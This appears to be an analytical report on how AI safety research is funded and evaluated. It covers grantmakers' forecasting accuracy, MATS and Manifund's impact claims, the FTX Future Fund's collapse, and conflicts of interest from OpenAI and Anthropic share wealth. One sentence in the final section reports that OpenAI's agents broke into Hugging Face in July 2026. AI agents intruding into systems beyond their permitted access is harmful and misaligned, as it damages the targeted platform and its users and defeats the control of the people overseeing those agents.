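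They lost most of their points because they struggled to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters call this ability resolution, and Open Philanthropy's was 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25. Someone would score about the same by sorting events into two equal groups, with 69 percent of one group and 31 percent of the other coming true. This is almost exactly as informative as the weak check discussed earlier, which had no value for a project that already had a 60 percent chance of being sound.

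This comparison may be too harsh. Investigators made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so they could probably do better with more time. They also made forecasts only for grants they were recommending, and projects are harder to tell apart once the obviously bad ones are gone.

What they forecast matters more. Prieto's examples include whether a grantee would hire certain staff, open in new countries or win promises from companies to stop caging hens. Other examples are whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant and whether a trusted expert would call the work "very good". About half of the forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13 percent covered four years or more.

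Most of these events come early in a theory of impact, so a grantmaker could forecast them all perfectly and still fund research that reduced no risk. Forecasts about renewal and experts' opinions also test whether an investigator can predict what colleagues and advisers will think. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal guide to forecasting, recognised that staff might never know whether a grant had caused a grantee's success, but they could at least check whether the events they predicted had happened.

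Prieto acknowledges weaknesses in the scoring. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too. Staff had not yet scored 36 percent of the forecasts that had come due, mostly because they wait until a grant comes up for renewal. Investigators also write their forecasts in the document that recommends the grant, which gives them a reason to sound confident.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing unflattering numbers, but it would be useful to know whether its staff have improved. In April 2025, its *Internal Forecasts* page still pointed readers to the 2022 results. Outsiders could also forecast the same outcomes to give the staff a benchmark. GiveWell (2024) tried this by posting some of its own forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus and other contributors offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments.

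### MATS and Coefficient's other successes

Coefficient Giving's best-documented success in AI safety is the MATS training programme. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the first grant was $250,000, when MATS was a side project run by students. The first cohort under its present name had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, discloses that his wife works at MATS.

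MATS has grown, and its alumni have found jobs in the field. But a programme this selective will pick applicants who are already skilled and keen to work on AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field without it.

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done instead of the program, allowing several answers. The most common answer, at 24 percent, was independent alignment research without a mentor, while 13 percent mentioned doing it with a mentor. 21 percent mentioned working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13 percent mentioned taking classes. The answers cover only that winter, so they don't show where people would have ended up. Someone who took classes might have joined an AI safety team a year later.

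The important figure is how many more people work in AI safety because of MATS. In this invented example, the programme trains 100 people at $50,000 each, and 80 of them end up in the field.

| How many would have entered the field anyway | Additional people in the field | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | $62,500 |
| 40 | 40 | $125,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $250,000 |

All three rows fit the 80 percent figure, but the programme is four times as cost-effective in the first as in the last. The table leaves out people who would have entered anyway but became better researchers through MATS, which makes the programme look worse than it is. But some alumni took jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good.

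MATS has tried to measure its effect on its alumni's research. It reports that 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46 percent of those it could have reached, answered a survey in 2024, and that 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. This figure looks stronger than it is because it includes people who answered "possibly". Alumni who remember MATS fondly may also have been more likely to answer, and nobody knows exactly what respondents would have published otherwise.

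Average outcomes among alumni may not matter much, because MATS thought it plausible, after its summer 2023 programme, that the top one to five scholars accounted for most of the impact. If so, a funder should want to know what those few people would have done without the programme. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wouldn't exist without it. If that's true, it could matter more than the employment figures.

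MATS could get a much better estimate by tracking the people it narrowly rejected. With 100 places and an admission rate of 4 to 7 percent, it must turn away more than 1,300 applicants per cohort. If 60 percent of the 100 who came closest to admission were working in AI safety three years later, the programme would probably have added only about 20 people to the field for every 100 it admitted.

Most of Coefficient's other claimed successes involve people using what its grantees produced. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions Cybench and LAB-Bench, which developers and testers use to check AI models for cyber and biological risks before release. It also mentions the British government's AI Security Institute, where researchers now do the kind of AI control work that Redwood Research pioneered. This is better evidence than a grantee's growth, because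 people outside the funder chose to use the work. But the list includes only successes and omits the disputed 2017 grant to OpenAI, so readers can't tell how many grants had no such effect.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) has also written that it regrets being slow to act on the view that more capable AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that a smaller donor fund had backed such work in the meantime. Coefficient then more than tripled its technical safety grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The earlier delay wouldn't appear as a mistake in a list of funded projects, because it consisted of grants that Open Philanthropy didn't make.

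Berger was sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI at first, and each year he half expected AI progress to slow. In the letter he says people who predicted rapid progress have been much more accurate than he was. The organisation's early decision to fund AI safety looks good partly because those forecasts were right. But predicting that a problem will become important takes a different skill from choosing projects that will help solve it.

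### Did $143,000 grow 53-fold?

Manifund makes the boldest claim about a single AI safety grant. In August 2023, four of its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group studying how AI models develop during training. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) argues that this money has grown 53-fold.

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, mostly from Manifund's regrantors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In June 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of that grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

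The idea comes from start-up investing. If a company sells the same share of itself in each funding round and raises 53 times as much in a later round, investors must think the whole company is worth 53 times as much. Manifund says it assumes a constant share and treats each year's donations as one round.

Even on those terms, the calculation doesn't account for early investors owning a smaller part of a company after it sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, its first investors would have kept 51 percent of their original share (0.8³), so their return would be about 27-fold. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

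| Version | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| Timaeus deserves half of the credit for the grant | 133-fold | $19.1M |
| Timaeus deserves a tenth of the credit | 27-fold | $3.8M |
| Only the $108 million that Coefficient committed at the start counts | 36-fold | $5.2M |
| Early investors' share shrinks as above | 27-fold | $3.9M |

Manifund calls its 20 percent figure conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. That's fair, but in two of the four alternatives this one grant does not repay the whole regranting budget, and in a third it only just does.

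A more basic problem is that the 53-fold figure measures how highly another funder thinks of the project, rather than a return. A start-up's investors can sell their shares and keep the money, while Coefficient's $160 million is a cost it bears in the hope of making AI safer. If Resolution achieves nothing, that money will have been wasted, and the regrantors will have helped to attract it.

Coefficient's opinion is still worth something, because it had given Timaeus $3.5 million in 2025 and so had some experience of the team before it made the larger commitment. But earlier funders had also relied on others' approval. Manifund says in *Why self-fund your regranting* that its regrantors' published reasons helped Timaeus when it applied to larger funders such as SFF. This makes the regrants more influential, but the later grants become weaker evidence that the regrantors were right.

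The regrants probably sped up Timaeus's work by only a few months. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 later the same autumn, and the founder, Jesse Hoogland, says Manifund's money let the group start months earlier than it otherwise would have. A few months could be very valuable if powerful AI is close. But SFF might have funded the group even without the regrants, so Manifund shouldn't take credit for everything Timaeus has done since.

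Several organisations also claim the same successes. MATS lists Apollo and Timaeus among the outcomes its alumni reported. Manifund also counts Apollo among its successes. Its regrantors gave Apollo $335,000, but Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given about $2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $316,000 in 2022, so it could claim a share of both Apollo and Timaeus. If every funder counts the whole of each success, their combined claimed impact will be several times too large.

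### The defence that one hit is enough

Manifund argues that in hits-based giving, a few successes are enough to show that a programme is worthwhile. This is a reasonable way to judge past spending. If one grant really did more good than the whole $5.2 million could have done elsewhere, the programme was worthwhile even if every other grant failed. Manifund chose its example afterwards, but this doesn't matter because it compared the benefit with the cost of all its regranting.

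But past success on this scale is weaker evidence of how well the regrantors choose, which is what a new donor needs to know. As calculated earlier, a bad funder that makes 60 grants has a 26 percent chance of at least one hit. Many people were funding small AI safety projects in 2023, and whoever backed the biggest winner could now publish a similar calculation. Manifund started that year with 14 regrantors, so even within one programme there were many chances for somebody to get lucky.

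Picking the best grant in hindsight also exaggerates its value when the measure of success is unreliable, for the same reason as the optimizer's curse. Later funding is a very noisy measure of impact, so the top-ranked grant probably owes some of its position to luck. Manifund chose most of its list of hits by asking an AI model to rank its past regrants, which saved time but doesn't remove this problem.

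Some of Manifund's smaller successes are more convincing, because in each case there is evidence of either what the person would have done otherwise or who used the work. One regrantor paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. He went on to found Eleos AI, which has carried out welfare evaluations of an Anthropic model. Another early grant gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, and researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for studying the inside of AI models.

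Manifund also suggests that donors look at who has made the best "returns" when deciding where to give. If donors measured returns by later funding, regrantors would do best by backing groups that Coefficient was likely to support. Donors would then lose much of what they want from regranting, which is judgement that differs from the largest funder's.

### A test that funders could afford

| Study | Who did it | What it measured | What it shows |
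|---|---|---|---|
| Early Long-Term Future Fund grants | Sempere, an outside reviewer | Public results of 23 grants | 11 did at least as well as expected. Six had too little information |
| Video game grant | An online critic | Whether one $100,000 project produced a game | One clear failure, which the critic selected |
| Longview's fund, compared with the Long-Term Future Fund | Townsend, for an organisation that had started Longview's fund | Mainly how grantmakers decide | No clear reason to prefer either fund |
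| Grantmakers' forecasts | Prieto, a staff member | 743 forecasts across all causes | Good calibration, but limited ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones |
| Alumni survey | MATS | Answers from 72 alumni | Many think MATS helped, but there is no comparison group |
| Timaeus regrants | Manifund | Later funding | A larger funder came to value the team highly |

None of these studies compares funded applicants with rejected ones. A funder could do this by tracking applicants who scored just above and just below its funding bar. If it scores proposals out of 10 and funds those above 6, a proposal with 6.1 is probably about as good as one with 5.9, so a large difference in what the two groups later achieve would be mostly due to the money.

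The Long-Term Future Fund's records look suitable for comparing accepted and rejected applications. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted half of the applications that passed an initial screen, so there should be a similar number of rejections. The managers gave proposals numerical ratings. They could also identify close calls, since the fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalised versions of grants they narrowly accepted or rejected.

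The fund's money troubles make a second comparison possible. It raised its bar at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. A researcher could compare those grantees with later applicants who had similar ratings but received no grant. This comparison would help if managers had raised the scores of applicants they liked to get them over the bar. But interest in AI grew quickly over the same period, so the later applicants may have had more chances to find work in the field.

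Three years after each decision, the researcher could check whether the person was still working on AI safety, whether they had finished the project and whether anyone had used it. Assessors should judge the work without knowing who received a grant. With 50 people in each group, luck alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the groups. With 200 in each, that gap would shrink to about 10 points, but the researcher would have to include people further from the funding bar.

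This would measure the effect of the money, but the funder should also test its own judgement. It could check whether the grants it rated highest did better than the ones it barely approved. It could also track rejected applicants who found money elsewhere, although they were probably better than the average rejected applicant because another funder chose them.

Spending five hours checking each of 400 applicants, at $100 an hour, would cost $200,000, less than 1 percent of the nearly $35 million the fund gave away. The researcher would need access to private applications and should publish only totals, since 52 of the fund's grantees in that period asked it not to publish reports on their grants. The study would show whether a typical small grant keeps someone in the field who would otherwise have left, though the best grants are probably not near the funding bar.

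A new fund could get a clearer answer by planning the study before it makes its first grant. It could set aside the applications closest to its funding threshold, check them for possible harm and choose which to fund by lottery. Before announcing the results, it should also ask every applicant for permission to contact them in three years.

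## What happens when a funder fails, changes its mind or changes hands?

A funder can follow up its grants in three years only if it still exists, and its grantees need continued funding to finish their work. Organisations in and around AI safety have twice lost funding for reasons unrelated to their results, once when a donor went bankrupt and once when another decided to support fewer causes. Far more money may be coming, but most of it is in shares of two AI companies, and nobody knows what those shares will be worth when their owners donate them.

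### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some of his colleagues. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The fund gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors, who accounted for 168 of those grants but only about $31 million of the money.

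That November, FTX couldn't pay back its customers. The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, saying the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

The regrantors had given the fund more than 100 separate opinions about what to support, but all the money came from one source, so every grant stopped on the same day, regardless of its quality. Unpaid grantees had little legal protection. Courts often won't enforce a promise to make a gift, and when they will, the grantee has to claim alongside the bankrupt company's other creditors.

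Grantees who had already received their money faced a different risk, called clawback. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can sue to recover some of its earlier payments. They can usually go back 90 days for payments that favoured one creditor over the others, and two years for transfers that cheated creditors. State laws often allow longer. An honest supplier has a good defence because it gave something of value in return, but a charity that received a gift has a weaker one. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to hand over nearly $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

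The threat of having to repay a grant could by itself stop a project. A researcher who had spent $120,000 of a $200,000 grant on salaries could not repay the full amount, and the safest choice was to leave the other $80,000 in the bank. FTX's collapse also hurt groups that had never taken its money, because the Future Fund's former grantees applied to other funders. Open Philanthropy invited applications from them, and the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for funding within weeks.

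If Bankman-Fried had moved a year's budget in cash to an independent charity, the fund could have kept its promises through an ordinary business failure. The cash would have been less help in a case of fraud, because the bankruptcy estate could have pursued it too. Grantees could hardly have detected the fraud when professional investors had missed it. But they could see that their donor's wealth was new and came mostly from one business, which was reason enough not to commit to three years of salaries based on a promise.

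### Good Ventures drops some causes

In 2024 Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it would stop funding several smaller areas, including wild animal and invertebrate welfare and research on whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, said in an online discussion that money wasn't the main constraint. He said controversial grants also took up the couple's time and energy, and that criticism of one grant could make their other work harder.

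Karnofsky had advised hits-based funders to accept controversy, but the donors have to live with the criticism while their staff choose the grants. The couple were entitled to decide how much criticism to accept, but their decision hurt projects that their own advisers still thought were good.

Good Ventures can therefore have great influence while refusing almost no individual grants, because nobody submits grants in an area it has ruled out.

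Open Philanthropy then asked other donors to fill the gaps. In 2025, it gave conservative groups working on AI policy as an example of grantees that might not suit Good Ventures. It said it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy was trying to attract donors when it made this claim, and nobody outside the organization has checked the figure. But the reasoning is plausible, because when the largest funder leaves an area, the next donor can choose from the best projects there.

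Many of the top grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group caps Good Ventures at half of its budget, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. The cap is dangerous when a donor leaves. If a group receives $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from others, and the others withdraw, it has to turn down some of Good Ventures' money or break the cap.

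The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (carried by WFTV, November 2026). Some donors now cover parts of what Good Ventures dropped. Macroscopic, for example, funds work on the welfare of AI systems. A solvent donor can at least give grantees time to find such replacements by announcing its exit early and paying a final grant.

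### Karnofsky hands over to Berger

Open Philanthropy's change of leader caused much less disruption. Alexander Berger, Karnofsky's successor, had shared the job of chief executive with him since 2021. Berger (2024) wrote in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* that Karnofsky had helped to run the organisation until July 2023. Karnofsky then spent most of a year on AI risk before moving to Carnegie, a think tank, in April 2024, by which time Berger had been a chief executive for almost three years.

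Berger credited Karnofsky with many of the organisation's central ideas, including hits-based giving and worldview diversification. Because Karnofsky had published his reasons at length, new staff could read them, and Berger could later explain in public where he had changed his mind. But a new leader also needs the donors' trust, which published reasons can't provide. The handover worked partly because Tuna and Moskovitz stayed and already knew Berger well.

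Open Philanthropy could lose a founder without losing its funding because it advised donors and had never owned most of the money. When an adviser's leader leaves, the donors still have their money, but they may not trust the next leader. If the donors leave, the adviser keeps its staff, files and contacts but can't pay for anything.

A foundation with an endowment is in a stronger position. Donors can't take back money they have given it, and its directors have to use that money for charity even if every founder has left. But new directors can interpret the foundation's purpose differently, and donors can still change their minds about the fortune they haven't yet given, or leave it to their children.

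| Arrangement | Who can refuse a grant | What remains if the donor loses interest | Minimum spending under American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, such as Coefficient | The donor or the body that pays | Staff, files and contacts | None |
| Private foundation | Its directors | All the money already given | About 5 percent of assets a year |
| Donor-advised fund | The charity that hosts the account | All the money already given | None |
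| Fund owned by a company | The company | Whatever the company leaves in it | None |

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly to show that it no longer worked mainly for one couple. It also organised its programmes into funds that other donors can join. By October it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. Having more donors makes Coefficient's staff less dependent on Good Ventures, but each new donor can add restrictions on what the staff may fund.

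### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves held by the grantee | A sudden loss of income | Money sits unused |
| Multi-year commitments | A donor's change of mind | The funder can't move the money to something better |
| Exit grants | An abrupt end to funding | The funder pays for work it no longer prefers |
| Several donors per grantee | One donor's failure | More applications and reports |
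| Written reasons for grants | The loss of whoever made the grant | Grantmakers' time |
| Named successors | A gap after a leader leaves | Two senior people for one job, and a narrower search |
| Term limits | A leader's fixed ideas and friendships | Experienced people leave |
| Spending down | Successors who drift from the donor's aims | Nothing is left for later |
| Perpetual endowment | A future without new donors | Much less money now |

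Reserves and additional donors are the only items on this list that would have helped the Future Fund's grantees much. A team that spends $2 million a year needs a $1 million reserve to survive six months without funding. If work loses a tenth of its value for each year of delay, holding that reserve costs about $100,000 a year. If the reserve cuts the chance that the team breaks up after losing its main donor by 30 percentage points, and a break-up would destroy $5 million of value, the reserve is worth holding when the donor has more than about a 7 percent chance of leaving in any year. Funders should therefore want grantees to hold reserves, but those who give less to applicants with savings discourage it.

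A multi-year commitment is only as reliable as the money behind it. A funder with $100 million can support 100 teams that each cost $1 million a year, or it can set aside three years of funding for 33 of them. If it promises three years to all 100 and hopes to raise the rest later, its grantees bear the risk that it won't. The Future Fund's grantees were in that position. Exit grants are much cheaper than setting aside several years of funding. Paying for six months after a refusal to renew costs less than 3 percent of a typical budget, as calculated earlier.

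A second donor adds little protection if both donors would leave for the same reason. A grantee whose only donor has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year has a 10 percent chance of losing all its funding. Adding a second such donor cuts that chance to 1 percent if the two act independently. But if each donor's 10 percent includes an 8 percent chance that a fall in AI shares drives both away, the chance of losing both is about 8 percent. A safety group funded by Moskovitz, Tallinn and some Anthropic employees faces this risk, because a fall in AI shares could shrink all three sources of money at once.

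If an hour of a busy grantmaker's time creates $8,300 of value, as in the earlier example, a two-hour memo explaining the reasons for a grant costs $16,600. That is well worth it for a $5 million grant, which a successor may have to renew or end, but far too much for a $20,000 one. Term limits are hard to justify for full-time AI safety grantmakers while there are so few of them. They suit board members and part-time evaluators, whom a funder can replace more easily.

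### Spend it or keep it?

A foundation with $10 billion that earns 5 percent a year after inflation can spend $500 million a year forever, or about $1.3 billion a year for ten years and then close. If powerful AI arrives within those ten years, the perpetual foundation will have spent up to $5 billion and will still have $10 billion that it did not spend in time, while the other will have spent up to $13 billion.

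In July 2026, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, debated this with Berger in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Reich argued that donors who believe AI will soon bring abundance should spend quickly, because philanthropy may have fewer problems left to solve afterwards. Berger agreed that donors with cash should probably spend faster, and said Coefficient was trying to.

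Reich doubted that most donors would do it. Even the wealthy have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, he said, whereas a widely read forecast of AI giving assumed something like 10 percent of philanthropic assets. He especially criticized donor-advised funds, in which a donor gets the whole tax benefit at once and can wait years to recommend a grant. The firm that manages the account also earns fees for as long as the money stays there. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average, far more than a typical foundation. Reich accepted that industry reports put the average at 15 to 20 percent, but pointed out that many accounts could still be paying out almost nothing.

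Reich also thinks rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to give everything away in their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. He suggests they could do all three by giving through an organisation like Coefficient. That would concentrate AI safety funding further, although Berger expects new donors to follow such organisations' advice well under half of the time.

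### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion at the end, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of the increase was its stake in OpenAI, worth $140.2 billion, and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares.

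In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience but didn't say when it would spend the money (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). If it spent $1 billion every year, as it plans to in 2026, the commitment would take 25 years to fulfil. It also hasn't said how it will divide the money between the two areas, so the total doesn't show how much will reach AI safety.

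The law constrains the Foundation less than its size might suggest. It must use its assets for charitable purposes, but because it is technically a public charity, it is exempt from the 5 percent payout rule for private foundations, which would require it to spend roughly $8 billion a year. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. Reich notes that it could legally meet its $1 billion pledge by putting much of the money in a donor-advised fund, though Berger doubts it would.

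The $25 billion is fairly safe from a fall in OpenAI's value, because the stake would have to lose about 85 percent before it was worth less than the commitment. Selling shares may be harder, because OpenAI hasn't listed. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) says a listing could come as early as 2027 and OpenAI is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $325 billion, before any dilution from new shares.

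The Foundation's board decides how to spend the money and also appoints the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both. Observer reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the Foundation's grants for AI resilience. A researcher who wants Foundation money to show that OpenAI's models are dangerous would therefore have to apply to a programme run by one of the company's founders.

The Foundation's defenders can point out that its control of OpenAI lets it improve safety more directly than any grant could. In October 2026 it also gave 163 community nonprofits $50 million in unrestricted money and left them free to use any AI product or none, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). But most of those groups provide local services or arts programmes and have no reason to investigate OpenAI. The local news organisations among them might investigate it,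 and unrestricted money makes that easier, at least until they need the grant renewed.

### Anthropic's fund, founders and staff

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. The fund holds 5 percent of the company, or nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Each time Anthropic's value rises by another 50 percent, its board may choose to add 2 percent more.

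The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported in October that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how it would govern the fund or when it would distribute money. Anthropic says it chose this form so it could pay people directly as well as give to nonprofits. The form also weakens the commitment, because a charity has to keep its assets for charitable use, while the owner of an ordinary company can usually rewrite its rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar complaint, and Elon Musk said Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* quotes both).

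*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's prospectus, says the fund's shares carry no votes until the fund sells them. An investor, Vijar Kohli, therefore seems to be wrong that the fund would give voting power to whoever ran it.

A single special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five people with no financial interest in the company. Because the trust chooses most of the directors who decide whether the fund grows, it is the fund's best protection if Anthropic's managers would rather keep the shares.

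The founders have separately made a public pledge to give away 80 percent of their own shares, but it will be hard for anyone to enforce. Employees have also pledged shares to causes of their choice, and Anthropic is obliged to match those pledges. It adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff give, and one for each that newer staff give. An early employee who donates $1 million of shares therefore brings charities $4 million in total. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for matching pledges made before 30 September.

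| Source | At $41.50 a share | At $83 (the listing price) | At $124.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, first 5 percent | $35B | $71B | $106B |
| Founders' pledge of 80 percent | $56B | $112B | $168B |
| Other staff pledges (TechCrunch's estimate) | $10B | $20B | $30B |
| Company's matching shares | $23B | $46B | $68B |

Adding these rows together could count some shares twice, because some of the founders' shares may also count as staff pledges. The right-hand column shows the price at which the board may enlarge the fund. The left-hand column is plausible. In the six weeks before the listing, prospective buyers' valuations of Anthropic fell from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, and some buyers considered $1.1 trillion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50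 and closed at $97.17 on the first day.

The owners can't quickly turn these shares into grants. Many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. The fund also owns almost as many shares as the 956 million Anthropic sold in its stock market listing, the largest in history, so a fast sale would probably push the price down. A nonprofit that hires now expecting this money repeats the mistake of relying on a promise from a donor whose wealth is in one young company, though there is no suggestion of fraud here.

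### When AI wealth pays for scrutiny of AI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then asked Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, to help investigate. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what investors think those companies are worth.

AI safety funding also depends on people with ties to particular companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. He left OpenAI's board over that conflict of interest but went on helping to run Open Philanthropy until 2023, and he joined Anthropic in early 2025. The connections predate the money, since Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

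There are several replies to this. Karnofsky no longer has any say over Coefficient's grants. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna said the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it wanted more independent funders because they could correct its blind spots. People who understood AI early were also always likely to know, marry and invest in each other, and if safety groups had refused money from all of them, there would have been much less scrutiny.

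Moving the shares to a nonprofit removes the motive of personal gain, but a conflict of interest remains. Imagine a charity that holds $10 billion of an AI company's shares and is considering a $5 million grant to investigate that company. If the investigation has a 5 percent chance of cutting the share price by 10 percent, it will cost the charity $50 million on average, ten times the size of the grant. Even an entirely selfless director could reject the grant, because that $50 million could pay for other good work. The charity can also be biased in favor of investigating the company's competitors, since a damaging report on one of them may raise the value of the charity's shares.

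Groups that want to slow or stop AI development are likely to be affected most. During the week of Anthropic's listing, some safety advocates published an open letter opposing the listing. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, joined a protest outside the company's headquarters to call for a ban on self-improving AI systems (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that such systems are the core of Anthropic's business plan, so a ban could wipe out much of the wealth meant to fund AI safety. Anthropic says it won't use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This prevents the company from buying political influence with the fund, but it also means the fund can't pay anyone to lobby for stricter AI rules.

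According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic employees get special votes on some matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and together with the founders they can overrule the trust. A pledge therefore gives an employee more power over the company even before any charity receives money.

The simplest remedy is for the donor to sell the shares and invest in something else before choosing any grants. The donor would give up the chance of further gains and the hedge against fast AI progress that Tallinn values in his own investments. A donor who wants to keep the shares could put several years' funding in cash into a separate fund for investigating AI companies, and let people with no stake in any of them decide how to spend it. This would prevent the donor from blocking embarrassing grants, but also from blocking bad ones.

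Money from outside the industry would be better still, but it is scarce. Even the British government's Alignment Project took a contribution from OpenAI. Until more outside money is available, a group that investigates AI companies should find out which shares each donor holds, and avoid getting most of its budget from shareholders in a company it is investigating.
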